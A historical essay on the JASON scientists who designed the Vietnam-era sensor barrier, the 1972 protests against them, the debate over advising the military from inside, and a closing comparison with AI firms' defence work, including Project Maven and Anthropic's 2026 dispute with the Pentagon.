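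The centre did not allow political meetings on its premises. Students and scientists occupied the university's main lecture hall, and some 300 people denounced the five Jasons as war criminals. Brown and colleagues report that only Wigner answered, saying, "I am flattered by your accusations. They are compliments for me."

Most Jasons would probably not have given such a provocative reply. Six days before the symposium, Hans Bethe had written to Vitale that Wigner and Wheeler belonged to the "far right", unlike the younger physicists who had worked on the barrier. Weinberg, another of the five, had helped write the study that argued against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

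The organisers moved the meeting to a suburban building, where a hundred riot police kept the protesters out amid violent clashes. The symposium evidently went ahead in some form, because its proceedings were published as a book the following year, although Ienna and Turchetti write that it could not take place.

### The Berkeley booklet

Brown and colleagues published *Science Against the People* in December 1972 to put the whole case against JASON in one place. Schwartz was one of its seven contributors. Between May and July they interviewed Townes, Marvin Goldberger, Donald Glaser and Kenneth Watson, one of JASON's founders, and had some conversations with Luis Alvarez, who refused a formal meeting. They admitted learning hardly anything new about JASON's projects, but they learned much more about how the men justified their work.

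The group sent each of the five men it had interviewed a draft to correct. Alvarez, Glaser and Goldberger cooperated, and the final text includes some of their comments. Watson replied that he had agreed only to listen, and that the draft misrepresented him. Townes wrote that few sentences were free of substantial error, and he warned of libel. The group asked both men to point out particular mistakes. Watson did not reply, and Townes repeated his objection without giving an example. The group published its accounts of the interviews anyway, along with the two men's letters of protest. Its accounts of what Glaser and Goldberger said are therefore more reliable than its accounts of what Watson and Townes said.

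The most damaging evidence in the booklet came from Congress. In 1970 the Pentagon had planned to close the organisation that General Starbird had set up to build the barrier, but by June 1971 it had decided to keep the organisation going under a new name, to develop sensors for use anywhere in the world. When a congressman asked who was responsible, Major General John Deane, who now ran the organisation, answered that members of its scientific advisory committee had persuaded John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, to reconsider. He named six people, including three Jasons (Garwin, David Caldwell and Harold Lewis, the chairman of JASON) and Seymour Deitchman of IDA.

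This was hard to reconcile with the idea that the Jasons had offered the barrier only as a way out of Vietnam. The six were advising as members of another committee, and Deane did not mention JASON. But the testimony showed that some of the same scientists still wanted to develop the technology four years after the barrier study, when its original purpose had largely disappeared.

Drell gave a physics lecture in Berkeley on 2 October, while the group was preparing the booklet, and stayed to answer questions. When asked what he worked on, he said, "I don't feel obligated to tell you." He argued that the government needed critics on the inside as well as the outside. The conversation ended when he asked Schwartz, whom he had once brought to Stanford, to go and debate someone else.

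### What the protesters wanted

The protesters never agreed on a set of demands. Vitale asked for a debate in a letter, and the Cargèse students would have settled for a discussion before the lecture. The Orsay collective wanted the Jasons to denounce JASON and the war before giving any lectures. The Columbia group wanted them to leave. Brown and colleagues wanted them to stop all work for the Pentagon and reveal whatever they knew about the military from the inside.

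The Jasons could not legally have done some of this. They had security clearances, and Ellsberg was facing prosecution for doing what Brown and colleagues recommended. But the members could have confirmed that they belonged to JASON, talked about the parts of the barrier study already in bookshops, or said what they thought of the bombing. Watson would not discuss even what the Pentagon Papers had made public. The Berkeley group also wanted universities to find out and publish which professors were consulting for whom, which would not have required anyone to reveal secrets.

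The advisers' silence about their war work made things worse. Few people in the lecture halls had a personal quarrel with Gell-Mann or Drell, and many must have admired them, but the audience faced a famous scientist who would talk about quarks and not about mines. Talking did not always help, though. When Drell spoke for ten minutes in Rome, he satisfied the first group of demonstrators but not the second.

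### Threats and replies

JASON members complained that the leaflets about them contained lies and distortions. Some of the charges were careless. In his letter about Trieste, Vitale wrote that JASON had advised on plastic fragmentation bombs, whose splinters do not show up on X-rays, and on the laser-guided bombs then falling on North Vietnam. JASON had studied military uses of lasers, but the barrier recommendation in the Pentagon Papers mentioned neither weapon. Ienna and Turchetti found that a group of European critics drafting an open letter that autumn at first excused "lies and distortion" in their side's propaganda by citing the lack of official information about JASON, but removed the passage before sending the letter.

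The lists of names caused the most bitterness. On 28 September Schwartz asked Lewis for an up-to-date membership list, or at least corrections to the 1970 one. Lewis refused in a letter of 4 October. He wrote that the correct names on the list outnumbered the wrong ones, but not overwhelmingly, and that SESPA had a miserable record, especially in New York, of disregarding truth and decency. One family, he wrote, had received "anonymous phone calls threatening the lives of the children". He added that Schwartz and other honest people had made such harassment seem legitimate, and that Schwartz had "no monopoly on outrage about the war in Vietnam".

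Schwartz and Martin Brown answered on 30 November. They called it "absurd" to compare threats by "a few frustrated and powerless people" with the killing of millions of Asians, which they said the Jasons had deliberately made easier. They wrote that SESPA did not advocate threats against individuals, but that officials and their advisers might drive some people to desperate acts by withholding knowledge and power from citizens. They were publishing the names so the public could hold the advisers to account.

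Lewis's letter asked what happens to a family when a stranger has its name and a reason to hate it. Schwartz and Brown replied with the scale of the war, which did not answer him, and their remark about desperate acts came close to excusing the callers. But Lewis did not claim that SESPA members had made the calls. His refusal also left the Berkeley group to correct the list as best it could. It removed four names, including Edwin Salpeter, an astronomer who had recently given up his membership, and added two, so the published booklet listed 41 names. Salpeter had already had to ask the Orsay collective to take his name off its material during the protests at Trieste.

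### Who left

The protests do not seem to have driven many members out of JASON. By December 1972, Salpeter, James Bjorken and Richard Blankenbecler, all on the 1970 list, were no longer members, and a fourth person on the list, Nicholas Christofilos, had died. Brown and colleagues learned this from a private source and gave no reasons, so any of the three may have left because of the war, the protests or something unrelated.

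The best-documented withdrawals came earlier and had other causes. Kistiakowsky stopped advising the Pentagon early in 1968 over the government's conduct of the war. Glaser came to feel that the government had used him and took no part in JASON after 1966, but he did not formally resign, because he wanted to keep his security clearance. Goldberger last participated fully in the summer of 1967, then stayed on as an adviser to the steering committee. All five Columbia physicists were still on the list at the end of 1972, after nine months of pickets.

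JASON grew from about 35 members in 1972, according to Physics Today, to about 60 in a 2019 news report carried by the radio station WAMC and about 70 in 2026, according to the Pentagon.

JASON also did not become much more open. In 1972 the Columbia group noticed that IDA's annual reports had become vaguer and hard to find after 1968, the year of the first big campus campaign. Lewis said he did not release names because of the harassment. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) still described the group as made up of "often anonymous scientists". The protests may have made JASON less open, which is the opposite of what their organisers wanted.

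The critics had more effect on the profession than on JASON. After Schwartz's amendment failed and another petition followed in 1969, the American Physical Society set up a Forum on Physics and Society, and *Physics Today* began to print arguments about the war that it would not have printed in 1967. Ienna and Turchetti add that SESPA and other radical groups later found less and less room in the forum.

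### Nixon and the science advisers

People in the White House did the most to reduce the influence of science advisers in these years. The most senior advisory group, the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), reported directly to the President. Eleven of the 41 people on the Berkeley list had served on it. In January 1973 President Nixon abolished PSAC and the White House science office.

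The protests are a poor explanation for this, because Nixon's complaint against the scientists was nearly the opposite of the protesters'. SESPA thought the advisers were too obedient, while the White House wanted them to be more so. Several past and present advisers had publicly opposed Nixon's missile defence system, and Garwin had also spoken out against the supersonic airliner that the administration wanted to build. Brown and colleagues heard that Garwin had forced the White House to release a secret PSAC report critical of the airliner by leaking word of it to members of Congress.

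When PSAC closed, JASON lost a route to the President. Townes had measured JASON's success partly by how many of its members went on to PSAC. But JASON worked under a Pentagon contract, mostly on technical questions and mostly in secret, so it gave Nixon less cause for annoyance, and it survived.

### From IDA to MITRE

In 1973 JASON left IDA for the Stanford Research Institute in California, and in 1981 it moved to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor that runs research centres for the government. The first move came within a year of the worst protests, and the two may be connected. IDA had been a target on campuses since 1967 and might have been glad to see JASON go.

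The timing is weak evidence, however, and the choice of host counts against the idea that JASON was trying to escape student anger. Stanford University had cut its ties to the research institute in 1970, after students protested against its war research. Changing contractors also met none of the protesters' demands, which concerned the work and its secrecy. The protests may have helped make the arrangement with IDA uncomfortable, but JASON could easily have had ordinary reasons to move too, such as money, office support or how much independence the host allowed.

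### The contract since 2019

The most serious threat to JASON came from the Pentagon, almost half a century after the protests. On 28 March 2019, two days before JASON's contract ran out, officials announced that they would not award another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* quotes an official who did not know the reason, and the research and engineering office that had made the decision would not discuss it. The office offered to pay for only one study. The loss of the contract mattered because other government agencies had used it to order their own studies.

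A Pentagon spokeswoman then told Defense News (2019) that the change made "the most economic sense for the department". The department would now buy studies one at a time, and other contractors could bid for them. The explanation had nothing to do with Vietnam or any public objection to JASON.

JASON had supporters elsewhere in the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the country's nuclear weapons, offered within weeks to keep it going. In June it gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reported that the NNSA later extended the arrangement for up to a year. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Pentagon in May to ask for a permanent home for JASON. They wrote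 that Congress had "long counted on their nonpartisan, independent, science-based advice" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

In December Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) noted that the contract would probably move to the Pentagon's acquisition office. The Pentagon still requested no money for JASON in its next budget. In late 2020 the federation reported that the House of Representatives had added $3 million to cover overheads.

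The Pentagon signed a new contract with MITRE, the only bidder, in early 2021. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, an entry on a website that tracks federal contracts, gives the ceiling as $47 million over about five years. That is roughly $9 million a year, compared with half a million in the mid-1960s, when a dollar bought about ten times as much. Studies under the contract covered subjects such as space systems, cyber security and the ageing of plutonium.

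By March 2026 the Pentagon had used 98 per cent of the money and had extended the contract to 27 August. In May it asked which organisations might want to run JASON after that. It planned to consider only research centres with federal funding or university ties, because of "the need for unbiased research", according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. Among other duties, the host would book the members' travel, hold at least four meetings a year and provide secure rooms. According to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078*, the Pentagon had also placed a one-year order with MITRE in March for JASON's support, worth up to $7 million. The group therefore had funding into 2027.

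## Were the scientists right to work from inside?

By 1972 many of the barrier's designers thought the war was wrong, as did the physicists who disrupted their lectures. "Ninety percent of us are doves," one Jason told the journal *Science* anonymously early in 1973. The two groups disagreed about whether a scientist who opposed the war could do more against it by advising the Pentagon or by attacking it in public, and about how much blame he bore if the Pentagon used his advice in ways he disliked.

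Some of this argument took place in the letters pages of *Physics Today*. According to Ienna and Turchetti, the editor rejected the Varenna statement in September 1972 but asked Lévy-Leblond for a letter instead, suggesting that it answer the point that JASON studies might have made possible the SALT agreements, the recent American and Soviet limits on nuclear weapons. Lévy-Leblond drafted a letter with Cini and three other physicists. They wrote that arms control work did not excuse recommending cluster bombs, that Jasons who spoke against the war were no less guilty for it, and that the Jasons' influence on American policy was an illusion. The editor accepted the letter after some revision and invited Drell, Gell-Mann and Dyson to reply.

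### Who made the barrier an addition?

Goldberger defended the barrier itself. He told one critic that the military was to blame for making it an "add on, and not a substitute" for the bombing.

He was right about the outcome, but the choice was McNamara's as well as the military's. McNamara had told the Joint Chiefs in September 1966 that he was not offering the barrier as a substitute for other operations. A year later, four days after he announced the project to the press, he sent President Johnson a memo that Bridger found in the Johnson Library. One risk he listed was that hopes for quick success might lead people to demand that the new system replace "other military measures". The memo did not name the bombing of the North, but that was the measure Kistiakowsky and his colleagues most wanted to replace, and McNamara had promised Kistiakowsky he would try to bring that about. He may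 have presented it to the President as a risk to protect the project from generals who already suspected its purpose.

Goldberger also thought JASON had little influence. When Brown and colleagues asked him why its members had failed to stop missiles with multiple warheads, he answered that their advice was "a one percent effect". He may well have been right, but an adviser with so little influence had no good reason to expect the Pentagon to use a new weapon only for the purpose he intended.

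### The defence from arms control

The other replies were mostly about nuclear weapons. Bethe reminded Vitale that he had worked on arms control since the 1958 test ban talks in Geneva, and he asked the critics for a "factual discussion" instead of comparisons with Nazi collaborators. Dyson thought the letter in *Physics Today* deserved "a reasoned answer", and wrote that he was proud to have advised against nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Drell was more dismissive and objected to what he called a "demand of political and moral purification".

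Salpeter wrote to Lévy-Leblond in December 1972 that working with the military was a dilemma for any "scientist devoted to peace". (Ienna and Turchetti give 1968 in their text but 1972 in their notes, and the later date fits the rest of the exchange.) He argued that the Jasons had given advice in the hope of preventing nuclear war, and that what had happened in Vietnam was the lesser of two evils.

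Brown and colleagues had already described this kind of argument, which they called the "positive-integral theory". Someone who holds it adds up all the good and harm the military does and finds that the total is good. They compared such a person to a man who sees policemen beating someone and joins in, because other policemen somewhere are helping old ladies across the street. The comparison is unfair to Jasons who had worked only on arms control, but it is a reasonable objection to defending the barrier by pointing to arms control, because a member could do one without the other, as Dyson did. He refused to work on the barrier, whose aims he considered "illusory", and remained a member. The arms control work could justify the barrier only if the group would have lost its access to the government by refusing war work, and none of the replies gives evidence of that.

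Salpeter had himself left JASON over the war. In May 1970, after American troops entered Cambodia, he sent his resignation letter to the chairman, Hal Lewis, and copied all the members. He wrote that he still believed in principle that one could do more good by "working from within", but found the Nixon administration's behaviour so reprehensible that he could not "do business as usual". He thought inside work could be right, depending on who was in power. That position was consistent, though less confident than his later letter suggests.

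### Kistiakowsky resigns

Kistiakowsky had reached his limit more than two years earlier. He was senior scientific adviser to General Starbird's organisation, which was building the barrier, and led a committee that included Garwin, Gell-Mann, Kendall, Lewis and Zachariasen. By the autumn of 1967 most of its members were unhappy. Zachariasen told Kistiakowsky that he had no interest in helping with a project that would serve "merely as an additional escalatory step", and several members thought the whole committee should resign. Kistiakowsky and Kendall argued against this, but Kistiakowsky agreed to warn McNamara that it was possible.

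McNamara's coming departure convinced Kistiakowsky to leave. On 11 December he wrote to McNamara that most of the committee planned to resign quietly. He found it "intellectually unacceptable" to stay with a project that, under the existing policy, would tend to expand the war. On 13 January 1968 he told the committee he was leaving. Gell-Mann and others urged him to lead a group resignation, but he said that each man should follow his own conscience, and that anyone who made a statement should criticise the general policy and not the project.

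Most of the others stayed. Zachariasen at first wanted to leave too, but he worried that one more resignation would make little difference. The rest preferred to wait, and when Johnson announced at the end of March that he would not run again, they decided to stay in the hope of a real change in policy. By staying, they gave up the threat of a mass resignation, which had probably been their strongest means of pressure. The threat might not have worked anyway, because engineers from MITRE, the military laboratories and several large electronics companies were by then doing most of the work, and the project could have continued without the professors.

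Kistiakowsky sent a carefully worded letter about the war to roughly a hundred acquaintances, many of them members of the National Academy of Sciences, and hinted in it that he had resigned. He received about seventy letters of support and one angry denunciation. Many respondents felt they had to explain why they were keeping their own posts. David Caldwell, a physicist on the committee, had considered resigning but thought he would have just as little effect outside. Wolfgang Panofsky, who directed Stanford's particle accelerator, had asked himself whether he would be more useful inside or outside the system and concluded that "neither appears too promising".

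Kistiakowsky's break was also less complete than the *New York Times* headline, "Top Scientist Cuts All Links To War", suggested. He kept advisory positions with the White House science committee and the arms control agency, and told a colleague that he had not "grown long hair". His views changed more over the next fourteen years. In 1977 he became chairman of the Council for a Livable World, which raises money for candidates who support arms control. In his last article, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1982, the month he died, he advised readers to "forget the channels" and build a mass movement for peace. He was writing about nuclear weapons, but his critics in 1972 had wanted much the same thing.

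### The effectiveness trap

In April 1968, a few weeks after Kistiakowsky's resignation became news, James Thomson published an article in *The Atlantic* about how the government had gone so wrong in Vietnam. Thomson was an East Asia specialist who had worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966. He called one of his explanations the effectiveness trap. An official who doubts a policy says little, or gives way, so that his superiors will still listen to him on the next decision. The same reasoning applies to that decision, so he may never speak up. It also discourages him from resigning in protest, because he would lose whatever influence he had saved. Thomson also noticed that officials could tame a dissenter by giving him a regular turn to object, which let everyone feel that they had heard the other side.

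The scientists avoided the simplest form of the trap. They told the Secretary of Defense in writing that the bombing had failed, and again the next year. At least one of them, Lewis, went further. He recalled in 1986 that the members had instructed him to tell the Pentagon that JASON wanted the war stopped, and that he went to see someone one level below the Secretary "and explained why the war was a dumb idea". He was looking back almost two decades, and his account is hard to reconcile with Brown and colleagues' report that Kenneth Watson told them JASON had never taken a position on anything. But Watson objected to their summary of his interview, and Lewis had chaired the group.

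The trap better describes how Kistiakowsky acted in public. When McNamara wanted him for the barrier, he hesitated because he would lose his freedom to speak about Vietnam policy, but he took the job. In November 1967 the chemist George Pimentel asked him to join an antiwar effort. Kistiakowsky declined because he did not want to endanger a classified project, although he wrote in his reply that the project would probably fail. Even after resigning, he kept his letter out of print so that he would remain useful to a presidential candidate, most likely Nelson Rockefeller, which is very close to the reasoning Thomson described.

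Thomson's point about tame dissenters also has a parallel among the scientists. At the end of 1967 Drell, then on PSAC, the President's science committee, wrote to Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig. Drell suggested studying expanded ground operations in the Mekong Delta and urged a halt to bombing in the far north of North Vietnam, partly to win back the trust of young Americans. Hornig passed the letter to the White House with the assurance that Drell had some worries but "has not let them get in the way" of producing useful technology.

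It is hard to say how much harm the scientists' public silence did. McNamara told senators in 1967 that more bombing would not stop the flow of men and supplies, so the public did not depend on the scientists for that conclusion. But people did not know that dozens of scientists with access to secret intelligence had reached it too. One Jason told *Science* anonymously in 1973 that "we blew it", and that when McNamara came to them in 1966 they should have refused and made a public statement.

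### What officials kept and what they discarded

Goldberger and Gordon MacDonald, who had both worked on the barrier, contributed to a PSAC report in the spring of 1968. The report concluded that more bombing in the North, including mining the harbour at Haiphong, would have only a marginal effect. It also made six technical recommendations, including night-viewing equipment for aircraft, laser-guided bombs, and a crash programme to improve bomblet mines.

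General Wheeler told the President that he agreed with the recommendations but not with "the rationale and conclusions of the study". Walt Rostow said that in "disposing of" the report he had concentrated on the six recommendations because they were not very controversial. Johnson had sent him the matter, remarking that he did not really regard bombing as a question of science. Clark Clifford, the new Secretary of Defense, thought the general conclusion was probably right, but he too promised action mainly on the technology. Bridger concludes that officials took the technical advice they wanted while "quietly disposing of" the rest, and in this case the letters support her conclusion.

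According to Brown and colleagues, Townes believed that PSAC had done better than JASON, though he rejected their summary. In their account, he thought some statements in the 1966 bombing report came "from the depth of the heart", whereas PSAC had been more careful and its report had reached Johnson a few months before the bombing of the North stopped. The dates are correct, but the letters Bridger found contain no evidence that the report influenced the halt. They do show that advisers who included two Jasons had recommended laser-guided bombs four years before protesters in Europe accused JASON, the wrong committee, of doing so.

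MacDonald drew quite different lessons from the barrier. In a talk for JASON's twenty-fifth anniversary in 1984, he said that a study needs a customer with the authority and money to carry out its findings, and that McNamara had been such a customer. The people doing the study should know the subject and work to their strengths. He praised the barrier's designers for keeping to technical matters, avoiding advice on management, and leaving others room to develop the system. (They had in fact given some advice on management, since they asked for a single task force to run the project.)

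As Bridger points out, MacDonald was praising the same things that had disillusioned Kistiakowsky. The two men were judging the study against different aims. The study succeeded if the scientists' job was to get a new system built. But if they wanted the system to end the bombing, they needed a say in how the Pentagon used it, and a purely technical study gave them none. General Westmoreland did not want them to have one, telling Starbird in October 1966 that he welcomed new devices from scientists but did not think it wise to involve them deeply in "tactical employment".

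### Depending on McNamara

Relying on MacDonald's powerful customer, McNamara, was also the scientists' greatest weakness. Kistiakowsky called him his "only channel for offering advice on policy matters". When Kistiakowsky pressed for de-escalation in 1967, McNamara replied that nothing could change until the barrier had proved militarily effective. The Jasons' second barrier study did not persuade him either. By Kistiakowsky's account, McNamara put him off by asking for another assessment of the bombing.

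That assessment was the December 1967 study, the harshest the scientists wrote. By the time they finished it, McNamara, the official most likely to use it, was leaving office. Kistiakowsky stayed loyal to McNamara and defended him to colleagues. One colleague, the Caltech biologist Max Delbrück, supported Kistiakowsky's resignation but reproached him for having trusted a man guilty of "dreadful errors of policy".

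Advisers could also make their case to the public. When the government proposed a missile defence system, Bethe, Garwin, Herbert York and Panofsky argued against it in public in 1968 and 1969, and Bethe and Garwin published a well-known critique in *Scientific American*. Garwin still received a second term on PSAC. Goldberger thought that JASON members' experience had made their opposition credible. Brown and colleagues suspected that the government tolerated Garwin's public dissent because his secret work was so valuable to it. Even if they were right, an adviser could evidently speak in public and keep his access. The Jasons made no comparable public argument about Vietnam while the barrier was being built. The ongoing war and the secrecy of the weapon would have made this harder, since they could not have discussed the sensors, but they could still have used published facts to discuss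 the bombing.

### Was the influence illusory?

The critics disagreed about how much influence the Jasons had. Cini, Lévy-Leblond and their co-authors called it illusory, while Brown and colleagues wrote that JASON had contributed "decisively" to prolonging the war. Both could be partly right if the scientists had real influence on weapons and almost none on policy. The response to the 1968 PSAC report fits this view, but the 1966 bombing study does not, because it gave McNamara arguments he used against sending more aircraft over the North. "Decisively" is also too strong. The sensors helped justify the air campaign in Laos, but supplies kept getting through, and the administration had its own reasons to keep bombing.

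Brown and colleagues were more persuasive about who should decide. Several Jasons had told them that each scientist must consult his own conscience about working for the government. Brown and colleagues replied that conscience should respond to what other people think, and that secrecy prevented this. When a decision could mean life or death for people all over the world, they wrote, "I will decide what is best" was an "enormously arrogant" attitude. They wanted the Jasons to answer to other scientists, their universities and the public. This is a serious objection, because under JASON's way of working nobody outside the government could compare the barrier's likely death toll with that of the bombing. It is less clear how accountability would have worked in practice, since some defence work has to be secret and the booklet left it to people on each campus to decide what to do.

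They also thought the Jasons continued because they were attracted by secrets, large budgets and "being where the action is". They rejected the idea that the scientists were politically ignorant and had not known what they were helping with, because good books on Vietnam were available by 1966. Goldberger partly agreed with them. He told them that working at high levels of government was "very seductive", but also that it was often much harder than criticising from outside. Vanity explains little in Kistiakowsky's case, because he took his post reluctantly and gave it up.

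In February 1973, *Science* published Deborah Shapley's long article on the dispute. She interviewed both sides, and Ienna and Turchetti think she treated the Jasons as the victims. Schwartz and Martin Brown complained in a letter that the Jasons had accepted a "secret and subservient" relationship with the Pentagon and cut themselves off from any other political role. The best evidence for their complaint is Kistiakowsky's refusal to join Pimentel. Shapley also quoted Fred Branfman of Project Air War, a research group that opposed the bombing. He granted that some Jasons might have done more good than others, but said this only made them "lesser, rather than greater, war criminals".

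### The Russell Tribunal

Some of the European critics had tried an alternative to working from inside. In 1966 the philosopher Bertrand Russell set up an unofficial tribunal to investigate American conduct in Vietnam, with the writer Jean-Paul Sartre among its members. It sent five commissions to Indochina, and their doctors studied injuries. Cini and the French physicist Jean-Pierre Vigier examined the weapons, and the mathematician Laurent Schwartz and the Japanese physicist Shoichi Sakata helped to assess their effects.

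Cini kept a notebook on his trip, from 31 March to 14 April 1967. He recorded the height at which aircraft dropped cluster bombs, how the bomblets scattered, and the pattern in which their steel pellets flew out, and took notes on napalm, phosphorus and defoliants. The investigators used such evidence to reconstruct a typical attack, in which a reconnaissance flight was followed by high explosive and napalm, then fragmentation bombs. Vigier added extracts from an American air force training manual on the psychological and social effects of bombing. The work mattered partly because the American government was denying that it used cluster bombs.

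The tribunal found the United States guilty of aggression and genocide. Its members had hoped to build a case for an official Nuremberg-style trial, but no government held one. The bombing of the North grew heavier while they were working in 1967. Ienna and Turchetti credit the tribunal with forcing Johnson and other officials to respond to its charges, and with adding to European governments' opposition to the war. They also report that American officials tried to silence the criticism through embassies in Europe and Africa, which suggests that they took it seriously. None of this shows that the tribunal changed a decision about the bombing.

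The tribunal changed what other scientists did. A group in Tokyo investigated Japan's support for the American forces, and the World Federation of Scientific Workers sent a commission to Vietnam at the end of 1970. After returning from that trip, the biologist Richard Levins and his colleague Richard Lewontin founded Science for Vietnam, which campaigned against the bombing.

The investigators worked outside the government, but they were not neutral. Their network included the National Liberation Front, which was fighting the Americans in the South, and they could hardly have worked in North Vietnam without Hanoi's permission. Some later scholars have called the verdicts biased. But the physicists published their measurements for anyone to check and produced nothing that either side could use as a weapon. The Jasons had better data and a reader who could act on it. On the evidence so far,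 neither group can show that it stopped the bombing, but the Jasons left the Pentagon with a new way to find targets.

### How historians have judged them

Ann Finkbeiner, who interviewed many Jasons for her 2006 history of the group, concluded that they had been naive and made mistakes but had not been immoral. She agreed with Drell that scientists must decide for themselves where to draw the line. Brown and colleagues had rejected this standard, which barely addresses what the rest of the public could expect from the scientists.

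Bridger is more critical. She too draws on later interviews, but she adds many letters and memos from the time. She presents Kistiakowsky as having put all his hopes for de-escalation into the barrier and feeling betrayed when the bombing continued. She doubts that the Jasons ever controlled the project's direction. The records she cites also show how uneasy the group was. At the start of 1968, its steering committee noted that three members had resigned, Dyson had tentatively offered to resign, and Glaser and Alvarez had become inactive. Ten people who had attended the 1967 summer study skipped the next one. The committee wondered whether competing meetings or low pay had kept them away, and voted to raise the pay.

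Christopher Twomey, in a 1999 article in *Minerva*, described the McNamara Line as a turning point for civilian scientists who advised on American defence. Kistiakowsky saw a similar change in the spring of 1968, when he said that professional military scientists, the aerospace industry and think tanks were largely taking over from academics. The Vietnam work probably sped this up, although the services had been building up their own staffs of analysts since before the war.

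Ienna and Turchetti are the most sympathetic to the protesters. They argue that historians have paid too much attention to scientists who advise governments and too little to those who investigate and campaign outside them. The tribunal is a good example, but they confuse the bombing study with the barrier report. This affects the argument because the same people then seem to condemn the bombing and propose the alternative in a single document. Goldberger told the Berkeley group that the "true Jason group" had worked on the barrier in Santa Barbara, and that it was wrong to credit JASON with the whole summer's work. Some Jasons, such as Glaser, did work on the bombing study. But not all the barrier's designers can take credit for that study, which slightly weakens the case for the designers.

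### What would have happened without them?

Glaser told Brown and colleagues that "smart scientists make better weapons than dumb ones", and others argued that if JASON refused to help, the Pentagon would find someone worse. Other people were willing to help. William McMillan, a chemist from the University of California, Los Angeles, spent two years in Vietnam as Westmoreland's science adviser and brought in about a hundred consultants. He worked on explosives to line the ditches beside trails, on ways to detect tunnels, and on a device that located enemy guns by sound. He was also sympathetic to heavier bombing.

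The sensors would probably have reached Vietnam anyway. The navy was already testing the microphone that the barrier's designers chose, and the army had begun work on devices for blocking trails. But without the summer study, McNamara would have had only the ground barrier, which Admiral Sharp had said would need seven or eight divisions. The scientists gave him a design that seemed affordable, and their reputations helped him press on despite the Chiefs' opposition. Without them, a system on the scale of Igloo White might have come later or not at all. The argument that someone else would have done the work is therefore weakest for the barrier, the project the Jasons most often defended.

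It applies better to their criticism of the bombing. The CIA was already pessimistic about the bombing, and in October 1966 Oleg Hoeffding of RAND drafted a report with similar conclusions. McNamara would have had evidence against the bombing without the scientists, although theirs came with more prestige and seems to have impressed him more.

Their public standing would have been harder to replace, and officials knew it. In March 1965 Spurgeon Keeny, a White House aide, urged McGeorge Bundy to meet Kistiakowsky, who was worried about the war. Keeny thought Kistiakowsky could help keep other Cambridge professors from "straying too far off the reservation". Two years later Hornig warned Johnson that scientists were among the people most worried about Vietnam and hardest to deal with, and wrote that "we continue to need their support". Many professors were already protesting by then, and a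 statement from the men who had studied the bombing might not have changed Johnson's mind, but he could not easily have dismissed them as uninformed.

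## How far does the case apply to AI developers and the military?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) now face much the same choice as the Jasons did. They can work with the military and try to limit what it does, or they can refuse. JASON itself reviewed AI research and its possible military uses for the Pentagon in a study dated January 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

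Some writers have already drawn lessons for military AI from the Vietnam War. Lindsay (2023), who cites Paul Dickson's history of the electronic battlefield, expects armed forces that adopt AI to need more elaborate organisations to run it. He warns of "unmanageable administrative complexity" and of unnoticed human suffering in long, limited wars. Igloo White fits this warning, since its staff counted trucks for years while the air force made no estimate of the villagers it killed. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns officers against trusting numbers too much. His example is McNamara's "body count", which measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and the truck counts would illustrate the point equally well.

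The blog post *When Caution Becomes Treason* (2026) goes further, describing a seventy-year pattern in which the Pentagon labels scientists with ethical concerns as security risks, removes them and then uses the technology they warned about. Its examples include the Vietnam War and the recent treatment of the AI company Anthropic. JASON fits this pattern badly, because the Pentagon wanted to keep Kistiakowsky and his colleagues. It used their technical work but ignored their views on policy.

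None of these writers is the source of the comparison that follows, between the barrier's designers and today's AI companies.

### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, approved Project Maven, which was to use AI to analyse video from drones. According to Lawfare, a colleague of Colonel Cukor, the officer who conceived the project, had paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model could do little more than show a white dot whenever a particular kind of object appeared. Google became one of Maven's contractors. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson said Cukor wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. She called this "a kind of Google Earth for war" and said Google was meant to make it.

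Thousands of Google employees objected in 2018. They argued that helping to target weapons crossed an ethical line, whatever the contract was worth, and they wanted a clear policy against ever building warfare technology. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

Google's employees won their campaign against Maven in a few months, while nine months of pickets at Columbia did not persuade any of the five physicists there to leave JASON. This is probably because Google needed its engineers, whereas the Jasons did not need the picketers. The employees' victory was limited, because Maven continued with other contractors and Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons in February 2025. That July the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it made Google's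 Gemini model available to military staff.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the company's $200 million contract collapsed because the Pentagon demanded to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose and Anthropic insisted on two limits. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* describes these as bans on mass surveillance of American civilians and on using currently available AI to select and kill targets without a human in the loop. The words "currently available" suggest that the second limit was based partly on a judgement about reliability.

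The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. OpenAI had meanwhile made its own deal with the Pentagon, which caused a backlash in the technology industry, according to CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026). OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the wording OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen part of the limit by changing its own policy.

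Anthropic won the first major ruling on 27 August, when Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI 2026), she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but the government could not order all federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

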